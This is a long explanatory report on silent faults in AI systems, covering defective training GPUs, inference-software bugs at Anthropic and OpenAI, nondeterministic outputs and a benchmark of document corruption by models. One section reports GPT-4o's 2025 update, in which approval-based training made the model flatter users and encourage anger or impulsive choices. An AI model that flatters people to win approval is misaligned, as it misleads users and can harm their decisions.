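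Each model in these experiments ran entirely on a faulty machine, which makes the problem look worse than it would be in a large cluster, where most machines work correctly. But the longest training run from scratch took only a few thousand steps, and the problem may be worse in longer runs.

### Twenty-three defective GPUs at ByteDance

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Ten had failed tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 were discovered when a training run crashed or behaved strangely.

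The crashes were misleading. In one incident, a GPU miscounted how many tokens to send to each part of a model. The program crashed several operations later because two blocks of data had different sizes, and the error message pointed to a correct line of code.

In another incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 went normally. It jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps. A software bug would typically have failed at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the machines offline.

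The usual way to find a bad GPU is a synthetic test, such as multiplying matrices at full load for hours. Zheng and colleagues report that such tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective devices, because many faults appear only with particular operations, number formats and values. The four GPUs with faults in matrix multiplication all calculated correctly in bf16 but failed in at least one other format. In another test, a GPU gave wrong results only for inputs within certain ranges, with errors smaller than 0.001. Temperatures, clock speeds and ECC error counts did not indicate a problem.

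The faults also appeared at different ages:

| When the fault first appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In tests before deployment | 25% |
| Within two months | 25% |
| Later, but within six months | 10% |
| Around a year after deployment | 40% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the later cases to ageing. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. However, a fault triggered only by particular data could have been present from the start and gone unnoticed until a workload included that data. The researchers also found that faulty GPUs usually make more errors over time, which supports ageing but does not rule out hidden defects in some of them.

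### How many repetitions a rare fault needs

Some of the GPUs went wrong every time the engineers repeated the workload that had raised the alarm. The rarest fault appeared in only 0.000001 percent of repetitions. The number of repetitions needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault follows from the same formula as the number of tries needed to extract a memorised passage. If the fault appears with probability *p* each time, it is

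*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a fault that appears in 0.01 percent of repetitions, *p* is 0.0001 and the engineers need about 30,000 repetitions (*n* = 29,956). They would need about 300 million for the rarest fault. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, at a rate of 0.01 percent, finding one defective GPU with an earlier replay method would use nearly three times as much computing as the full training run.

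### Why the order of additions matters

Finding a faulty GPU by comparison is difficult because healthy machines can also disagree. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With bf16, where neighbouring numbers above 256 are 2 apart:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 lies halfway between two bf16 numbers and the standard rule rounds it down to 256 both times.
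- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258, because the computer adds the small numbers first.

Formats with more bits have smaller rounding errors, but the order of addition can still change the total. On a GPU, thousands of parallel calculations may add their results to a total in whatever order they finish. When a network link fails, the communication software may also combine gradients along a different route. Zheng and colleagues found that even reducing the number of GPUs in a run changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

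Deterministic replay removes these differences. Engineers repeat the computation with the same checkpoint, data and random numbers, and fix the order of all additions and messages. Healthy machines must then give results identical to the last bit. The software can still shuffle the training data, as long as it uses the same order in the replay. At ByteDance, running all training this way changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent.

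### SDCHunter's two phases

Zheng and colleagues built a system called SDCHunter around deterministic replay. A large training run keeps several copies of the model, each on its own group of GPUs, and divides each group into stages that handle successive layers. When a run crashes or its loss behaves oddly, the first phase narrows the search to one group:

1. SDCHunter divides the groups into two halves and reloads the last checkpoint.
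2. Both halves process the same data.
3. Wherever results pass from one stage to the next, the software calculates a short fingerprint of them.
4. If the fingerprints differ, the software looks for the group that disagrees with the majority. If there is no majority, it repeats the work on spare machines.
5. The engineers remove the suspicious group and restart training on the others.

This phase replayed fewer than 100 steps in practice, and training resumed within an hour. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, the fingerprints slowed training by 1.1 to 3.9 percent.

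In the second phase, the suspect group and a healthy one repeat the problematic step while the software records a fingerprint of the results inside every layer. The first difference identifies the faulty operation and the GPU that performed it. This took less than an hour and did not delay the main run. Checking every operation on the whole cluster would be impractical, because such detailed checks added 684 percent to the running time. Such checks can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs, the error rate fell under heavy monitoring, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations.

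SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time the paper was submitted. The table compares SDCHunter with other methods on real cases and simulated faults.

| Method | Confirmed defective GPUs found | Simulated faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test (GPU-Burn) | 20.0% | not reported |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30.0% | not reported |
| Tests with inputs chosen to reveal faults (PEPPA-X) | 37.5% | not reported |
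| Watching the loss and the gradient's length | 25.0% | 16–17% |
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% | not reported |
| SDCHunter | 100.0% | 91% |

The 100 percent figure covers only GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective, so it leaves out any defective GPUs that nobody suspected. The result for simulated faults is a fairer estimate. Rare faults must also be harder to find than the short replays suggest, because a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 100 steps.

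Hardware Sentinel, Meta's system for spotting defective processors from patterns of software failures, did badly in ByteDance's study, which looked only at GPUs in language-model training. Meta (2025) reports that the system outperformed testing-based methods by 41 percent across Meta's data centres. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Meta measured a mixed fleet of hardware and applications.

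### Checksums for matrix multiplication

SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong. Checksums can test calculations while training continues. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check a product without repeating it. Take the product

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon separates the two rows. Adding up each row of the result gives 41 and 93. The other route to these totals starts with the second matrix, whose rows add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives

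1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

The totals agree. If a faulty processor had returned 51 instead of 50, the second row would have added up to 94, and the check would have failed. A similar check on the columns would show which number in the row was wrong. The row check can miss two errors in the same row if they cancel out. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the row check adds only about 17 million.

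Rounding makes this harder, because the two calculations round differently and their totals rarely match exactly. The software has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss a hardware error that is equally small. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their defective machines, the method raised frequent alarms on only one. They suggest that the errors were too small to detect, that the extra computation made the faults rarer, or that the faults lay outside matrix multiplication.

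*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a second system from ByteDance, which avoids part of the rounding problem. GPUs multiply bf16 numbers but keep the running totals in a more precise 32-bit format, and AEGIS calculates its checksums from these totals before the GPU rounds them to bf16. When the checksums were calculated from the rounded results instead, an injected error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably.

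When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves a small part of the calculation and repeats it later, when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It reports a fault only if the two results differ.

AEGIS also checks calculations that training software already repeats. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical. This method caught 12 of the 18 incidents AEGIS found, partly because it covers operations other than matrix multiplication and partly because AEGIS used checksums on only a sample of calculations.

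| | SDCHunter | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | After a crash or an odd result | Throughout training |
| What it compares | Two groups of GPUs doing the same work | Checksums, or two calculations of the same result |
| What it found | 40 defective GPUs | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs |
| Slowdown | 1.1–3.9% in tests | 0.86% in production |

ByteDance's 18 incidents occurred over 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 1.9 million. Meta's six interruptions work out to about one per 3.5 million. But only three of ByteDance's incidents caused a visible failure, so counting interruptions, as Meta did, probably misses most of the corruption.

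Lei and colleagues found only one more faulty GPU by other means, and it had failed in an operation AEGIS did not check, but they can't rule out others. A GPU that makes exactly the same mistake twice could pass AEGIS, which compares a GPU with itself, whereas SDCHunter would compare it with a different machine. All 18 incidents were intermittent, the kind AEGIS is best at finding.

Error-correcting code (ECC) does not catch every memory error. In one incident, a single bit of a number changed while it was in a GPU's memory, and ECC did not report it. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, had ruled out memory as a source of their cases. In another incident, a GPU passed every offline test after a restart and failed again a month later, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. AEGIS caught a bug in the training software that looked like a hardware fault. Faults in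 compilers and configurations can also corrupt results on healthy chips.

### Wrong arithmetic in models that people are using

Researchers have studied corruption in finished models for longer than corruption in training, but mostly with simulated faults. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) also uses fault injection. Altenbernd and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found that a language model's size and how it was fine-tuned affect its vulnerability. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who found that random bit flips noticeably worsened language models' output and that larger models were no more resistant.

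None of this shows how often real processors corrupt the answers that users receive. In *Resilient AI*, a presentation from Meta, Rabinovitsj says the typical result is faulty recommendations, which can affect privacy, security and policy, but this does not measure the risk.

Serving a model doesn't normally change its parameters, so one arithmetic error should affect only one answer. The effect could last longer if the wrong result were saved in a prompt cache, or if the error were a flipped bit in the stored parameters. Within an answer, one wrong token can change everything after it.

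A provider has less to check such an answer against than a training team does. It cannot track the loss, because the correct next token is unknown, and statistical monitoring of output quality may not detect a few bad answers from one machine. Repeating a request on another machine proves little unless the provider keeps the random choices and the order of additions the same. That order can change even on healthy hardware, because the number of requests a machine processes together varies.

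## Faults in the software that runs a model

A model can give bad answers even on healthy processors if the software around it is faulty. The software might use a wrong setting, leave out part of the conversation or choose the next token incorrectly, and the user would still get fluent text with status code 200.

Two Anthropic reports describe such faults in unusual detail. A postmortem from September 2025 covers three bugs that degraded Claude's answers that summer. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, mainly concerns Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

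### The layers between a model and its user

A request passes through several layers of software, and each can lower the quality of the answer in its own way:

| Layer | What it does | What a fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Product settings | Set defaults, such as how long the model reasons before it answers | Cut the reasoning short |
| System prompt | Adds the developer's standing instructions to each conversation | Make the model leave out useful steps |
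| History and cache | Assemble the earlier conversation and reuse stored results | Leave the model without information it needs |
| Routing | Chooses the model and the server | Send the request to a weaker model or an unsuitable server |
| Numerical code | Calculates a probability for every token | Produce wrong probabilities |
| Token selection | Picks the next token | Pick a token to which the model gave a low probability |

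Each layer passes on correctly formatted data, such as a prompt, a list of probabilities or a token, even when the values are wrong, so the next layer reports no error.

### Requests that go to the wrong place

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens, which the company was about to introduce. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests, although Anthropic does not explain why. At first the fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which inadvertently sent more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

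The fault affected many more people than these percentages suggest, because one person sends many requests. About 30 percent of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. At a rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sent 50 requests would have a 33 percent chance of at least one going to the wrong type of server (1 − 0.992⁵⁰), if the requests were independent.

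Once a server had answered a request, the routing software usually sent that server the follow-up messages too. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took until 18 September to reach all customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI had a different routing failure when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT used a router to assign each prompt to one of four variants of the model, with an optional mode for longer reasoning (VentureBeat, *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*). Part of the router broke for "a chunk of the day", and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Altman also promised to make it clearer which model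 was answering (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Providers sometimes send a request to a weaker model on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and redirect high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the monitor gets a weaker model, as with a routing bug, and can't tell unless the product displays a notice. OpenAI planned to add such notices, according to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum.

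### How the most probable token disappeared

Anthropic's other two faults of August 2025 affected the choice of tokens. On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPUs. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions had a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers undid the change on 2 September and have since added a test for unexpected characters.

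The third fault was harder to see. Claude chooses its words by top-p sampling. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of these at random. Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and the threshold is 0.99. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Probability | Chance of selection, normally | Chance of selection if the top token is missing |
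|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.900 | 90.9% | 0% |
| Sydney | 0.060 | 6.1% | 60% |
| Melbourne | 0.030 | 3.0% | 30% |
| a | 0.006 | 0% | 6% |
| located | 0.004 | 0% | 4% |

Normally the software keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.99, and divides each probability by 0.99. If "Canberra" disappears from the list, the probabilities of the other four tokens add up to 0.1. The software keeps all four, divides each probability by 0.1 and will most likely write "Sydney". The model gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 in both cases, but in the second the software could not choose it.

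The bug came to light in stages:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the software on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Temperature is the setting for randomness, and at zero the software should always take the most probable token. They added a workaround for this case.
2. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit bf16 format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) had converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. The operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable. In bf16, for example, 0.9 becomes about 0.898, so a search for a token with a probability of at least 0.9 could come up empty.
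3. In late August 2025, they installed new code that removed this disagreement. They also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.
4. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in an operation called approximate top-k. This operation finds the most probable tokens quickly, at the price of possible mistakes among the least probable ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it returned completely wrong results and could lose the top token.

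Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one and whether debugging tools were on. The defective GPUs at ByteDance similarly made fewer errors under heavy monitoring. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation, which by then was only slightly slower.

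Other providers have reported similar symptoms. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex, its programming agent. In some answers the model switched languages mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean. The cause was a bug in code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and it affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* reports that the Chinese company's GLM-5 models produced garbled text, repetition and rare characters under heavy load. The company handles hundreds of millions of calls from coding agents a day.

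### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, a setting at which one would expect identical answers. This happens even when nothing is broken. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues against the usual explanation, which is that a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order and this affects rounding. When a model generates text, its software normally contains no operations whose result depends on which calculation finishes first. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests twice, it gives exactly the same answers.

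The number of requests that arrive at the same time can change a model's output for the same prompt. With a large batch, each processor core can add up the numbers for one request from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines their results. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, and therefore how they are rounded. The differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal probabilities, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

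To see how often this happens, the researchers had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answer the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

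Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations that add up many numbers, so that the order of additions stays the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The remedy has a cost in speed, which the researchers measured with a smaller model on one GPU:

| Software | Time for 1,000 short answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 seconds |
| Fixed order, first version | 55 seconds |
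| Fixed order, improved version | 42 seconds |

The improved version took about 60 percent longer than the ordinary software. The researchers had made little effort to optimise it, so a provider could probably make it faster, but someone who only wants good answers gains little from the slower version.

A fixed order of calculation is more valuable to engineers who compare answers to find a fault. It can also matter in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on them. If the software that generates the answers rounds differently from the software that trains the model, they compute slightly different probabilities. In one of the lab's training runs, the reward collapsed partway through. A standard correction prevented the collapse, and so did making the two sets of calculations identical.

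### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that the agent had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the model's parameters. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
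| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Nothing malfunctioned, but users wanted better answers |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | The model did worse on programming |

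Only the lower effort was a deliberate trade-off, giving up some quality for speed. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change inside the program and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". A user who had dismissed the announcement would have seen a program that worked normally but gave worse answers, just as with a bug.

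A coding error caused the deletion of old reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. After an hour without activity, the conversation is no longer in the prompt cache and the servers have to process all of it again, so Anthropic wanted to shorten it once at that point by deleting old reasoning. Instead, the software deleted reasoning with every new request for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working, with less and less information about why it had started. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning for its current task.

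The repeated deletions also changed the text from one request to the next, so the servers could not reuse stored results. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. The fault therefore lowered the share of requests served from the cache, which companies routinely measure, but a team investigating a loss of intelligence would not necessarily check that figure.

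Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction unintentionally reduced quality, but several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name the test or report results for the others, so 3 percent is not an estimate of the overall loss.

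### Conversations damaged on the way to the model

The two silent failures in Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* involve gateways, the software that relays requests to AI providers. The model worked correctly in both cases.

In one of them, a model calls two tools at once, for example to open the files a.rs and b.rs. The model's answer arrives in pieces, each numbered to show which call it belongs to. A gateway called LiteLLM restarted its count with every piece and numbered them all 0, so the receiving program joined the two requests into one meaningless string and saved it in the conversation history. The failure appeared only on the next turn, when the program sent the history back and got an error about badly formed data, which made the network look like the cause. LiteLLM's developers fixed the bug by having the gateway keep count across the whole answer.

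Pandey and Singh discovered the other fault in their own test software, which stored the histories of many conversations in one shared place:

1. Two tasks read the stored history at almost the same time.
2. Each adds its own message and waits for the model to answer.
3. The faster task saves its version.
4. The slower task saves its version over it, and the faster task's message disappears.

Messages from one conversation could also end up in another. The system preserved content almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but its score fell to about 28 percent with 100, even though every request still returned status code 200. Giving each conversation its own copy of the history solved the problem. The test used simulated providers and an unusually careless design, so the 28 percent figure can't be applied to commercial gateways. But in a real service, the same mistake would corrupt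 answers and show one customer's messages to another, as in the ChatGPT fault of 2023.

*Failure Atlas* has no entry for faults in a model's behaviour. Pandey and Singh found no report of one that was specific, verifiable and explained by a known mechanism, and they conclude that such faults are especially hard to document. However, they searched the public bug lists of only three gateways, and the companies that run the models are more likely to have the evidence. Anthropic's report on the missing token, for example, gives a mechanism, dates and the affected models.

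### Why reviews, tests and staff missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers try out changes and releases new software to a small group of users first, but these checks did not reveal the bugs of 2025. Benchmark results varied too much from run to run, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept its scores up. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine change that day to how work was distributed.

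The deletion bug of 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce. One of them, which altered how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many employees also used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

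Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, and the engineers already knew which code was at fault, so it doesn't show how reliably Opus 4.7 would find such bugs in everyday work.

The company has since promised to have more employees use the public version, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. Wider tests can detect a drop of a few percent only if they contain enough cases, as discussed in the section on detection.

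All of this comes from Anthropic's own accounts, which rely on records that outsiders can't inspect. Some users doubt the stated motives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes one who suspected that the company deleted old reasoning to save money rather than to shorten waits. Another user claimed that the length instruction was still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. InfoQ presents this as independent confirmation, though it comes from a single user.

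The best outside evidence comes from Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun changing code straight away instead of studying it first. InfoQ considers her findings a close match for the causes Anthropic identified, but the timing fits less well. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, Laurenzo dated the decline from the beginning of the year, two months before the first change on Anthropic's list. Anthropic may have missed an earlier cause, or the files may not measure reasoning reliably, since Anthropic had also made the model's reasoning less visible to users.

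OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found several smaller causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware did slightly worse in tests, and the team took it out of service. Quality also fell each time Codex summarised a long conversation to make room in the context window, which was happening in a growing number of sessions. To narrow the search, engineers removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off, and they had all employees use the same setup as customers.

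OpenAI's investigators still missed at least one fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a security measure that reached users on 1 October, 30 days before OpenAI published its findings. Programs that Codex started could receive different system settings from the user's own and fall back to another way of working with no obvious error message. This happened only in the released version of the software. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. This account comes from Fitch, who found the fault, but it refers to public bug reports and release notes.

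### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage anger or impulsive decisions. The fault lay in the model's training, not in the software that ran it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a likely cause of the model's flattery. During training, a model learns to give answers that score well on several reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery, even though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

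OpenAI's tests generally gave good results, but none of those it required before a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". The company weighed their impression against the good results and released the update.

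OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, feedback and internal data had convinced it that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and says it will hold back a release if testers' impressions are bad, even if the measurements look good.

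## Errors that models introduce into work they are given

A model can damage a document while editing it even if the software around it works perfectly. Suppose a user asks an assistant to convert the prices in a 4,000-token contract from dollars to euros, and the assistant does this by writing out the whole contract again. The model has to predict every token, including those in clauses that should stay the same. If it got each token right with probability 0.9999, and mistakes were independent, the chance of a contract with no mistakes would be 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 67 percent.

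A model asked to update the prices in a contract may also change the notice period. The user will probably check the prices but may miss the other change, because a wrong notice period looks as plausible as the right one and the file opens normally. IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* describes the same risk in a spreadsheet, where a request to change columns A and B can damage columns C and D.

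### How DELEGATE-52 measures the damage

To score an edited document, researchers normally compare it with a correct version, which an expert has to write for every task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by using pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. In one example, a model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session with no record of the first, merges them in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts.

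If *s* is the original document and *ŝ* is the document that comes back after this round trip, then

score = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where sim is 1 if the two have the same content and 0 if nothing has survived. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead, or moving the butter to another place in the list, does not.

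The benchmark has 310 test cases. Each contains real documents, 5 to 10 pairs of edits, and related files that the model does not need. The main experiment consisted of ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with each round trip starting from the result of the one before. The model received the files as text and wrote out the changed ones in full.

### Results for 19 models

All 19 models lost content, about 50 percent on average. The three best kept 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 percent, an average loss of 24.8 percent. The table shows six of the models. Its third column gives the score each model would have reached if it had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip.

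| Model | Score after one round trip | After ten, at a constant rate | After ten, measured | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
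| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 0.1% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving the code without loss. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured text than on ordinary prose. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 percent on science and engineering documents and 89.9 percent on everyday ones such as recipes. Laban and colleagues connect this to training, because developers can reward a model automatically in fields where a program can check the answer. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, one participant asked whether the Python result might partly reflect how the benchmark scores it. The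 question is reasonable because each field has its own scoring program, and a lenient one would hide damage.

The researchers also tried nine image-editing models on six photographs. The best scored about 30 percent after 20 interactions. That score is hard to compare with the text results because it measures colours, structure and pixels. A photograph can lose many points when a model turns it into a Van Gogh painting and back, yet still show the same scene.

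### Why the losses slow down

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8 percent of the content after one round trip and 80.9 percent after ten. If it had lost 3.2 percent of the remaining content every time, it would have kept 0.968¹⁰, or 72.2 percent, after ten. The loss slowed from 13.4 points in the first five round trips to 5.7 in the last five. Every session started without any memory of the others, so the model could not have learned from earlier round trips to make fewer errors.

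An average can slow down in this way when damage is concentrated in some documents. Suppose a quarter of all documents lose 12.8 percent of their content on every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The averages are then

after one round trip: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.872 = 0.968
after ten: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.872¹⁰ = 0.814

This is close to Gemini's result, although no document's rate of loss ever changes. The quarter is hypothetical, but Gemini's actual losses were also uneven. In 61.9 percent of its runs, the score never fell by 10 points or more in a single round trip. Drops of that size in the other runs made up 86.3 percent of its total loss.

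Repetition probably contributes as well. Most test cases had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips repeated earlier tasks. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1 percent when it repeated one pair of edits ten times and 66.9 percent when the pairs varied. Someone who gives an assistant a different task every day could therefore see more damage than the main results suggest.

The damage also kept growing when the test was extended to 100 interactions. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 percent after 20 interactions and 58.7 percent after 100. A short test can be misleading about which model to trust with a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after one round trip, but Kimi was almost 16 points ahead after ten.

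### Deleted and altered content

Because most of the loss comes in a few large drops, a user may see several good edits before a bad one. How easily she notices the bad one depends on whether the model has deleted something or altered it. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after a round trip:

deletion = 1 − coverage
corruption = coverage − score

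Coverage is the share of the original elements that remain. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 0.7, its coverage is 0.9, so deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 lost and corruption for the other 0.2.

Deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, which were among the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The better models damaged documents less, but most of their damage was incorrect content, such as a wrong amount, which is harder to notice than a missing page because it doesn't make the document visibly shorter.

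### Objections to the benchmark

People rarely ask an assistant to split their accounts and then merge them again. The reversal makes scoring possible, but the score covers both edits together, so it is unclear how much of the error came from each. If both were equally harmful, Gemini would lose about 1.6 percent per edit (1 − √0.968). One Hacker News participant suspected that most errors occur in the reversal. If so, ordinary edits would lose less than 1.6 percent.

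The scores may also be too high, because a model that carries out only part of an edit has less to reverse. Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge 12,409 individual edits. By its judgments, models at least partly attempted 93.8 percent of them, but carried out 16.7 percent only in part. Because the test relies on reversing edits, the exact rate of loss could be higher or lower than measured. The damage is still real, because a correct pair of edits would have restored the document.

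The finding about tools is easier to dispute. The researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. After 20 interactions, the models' scores for preserving content were on average about 6 points lower than without tools. With tools, the models made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and processed two to five times as much input text, and models tend to become less accurate as input gets longer.

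Willison objected on Hacker News that a model which reads a file and then writes the whole file is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The programming agents people use have commands that replace or insert a specific piece of text. He acknowledged that the models could have done the same by running code, and the better ones did so more often. GPT-5.4 used code for 45 percent of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10 percent. GPT-5.4 lost 3 points more with tools than without them, and GPT-4.1 lost 9 more. This is good evidence that just adding tools is not enough, but weak evidence about well-designed editing tools, which the experiment did not include.

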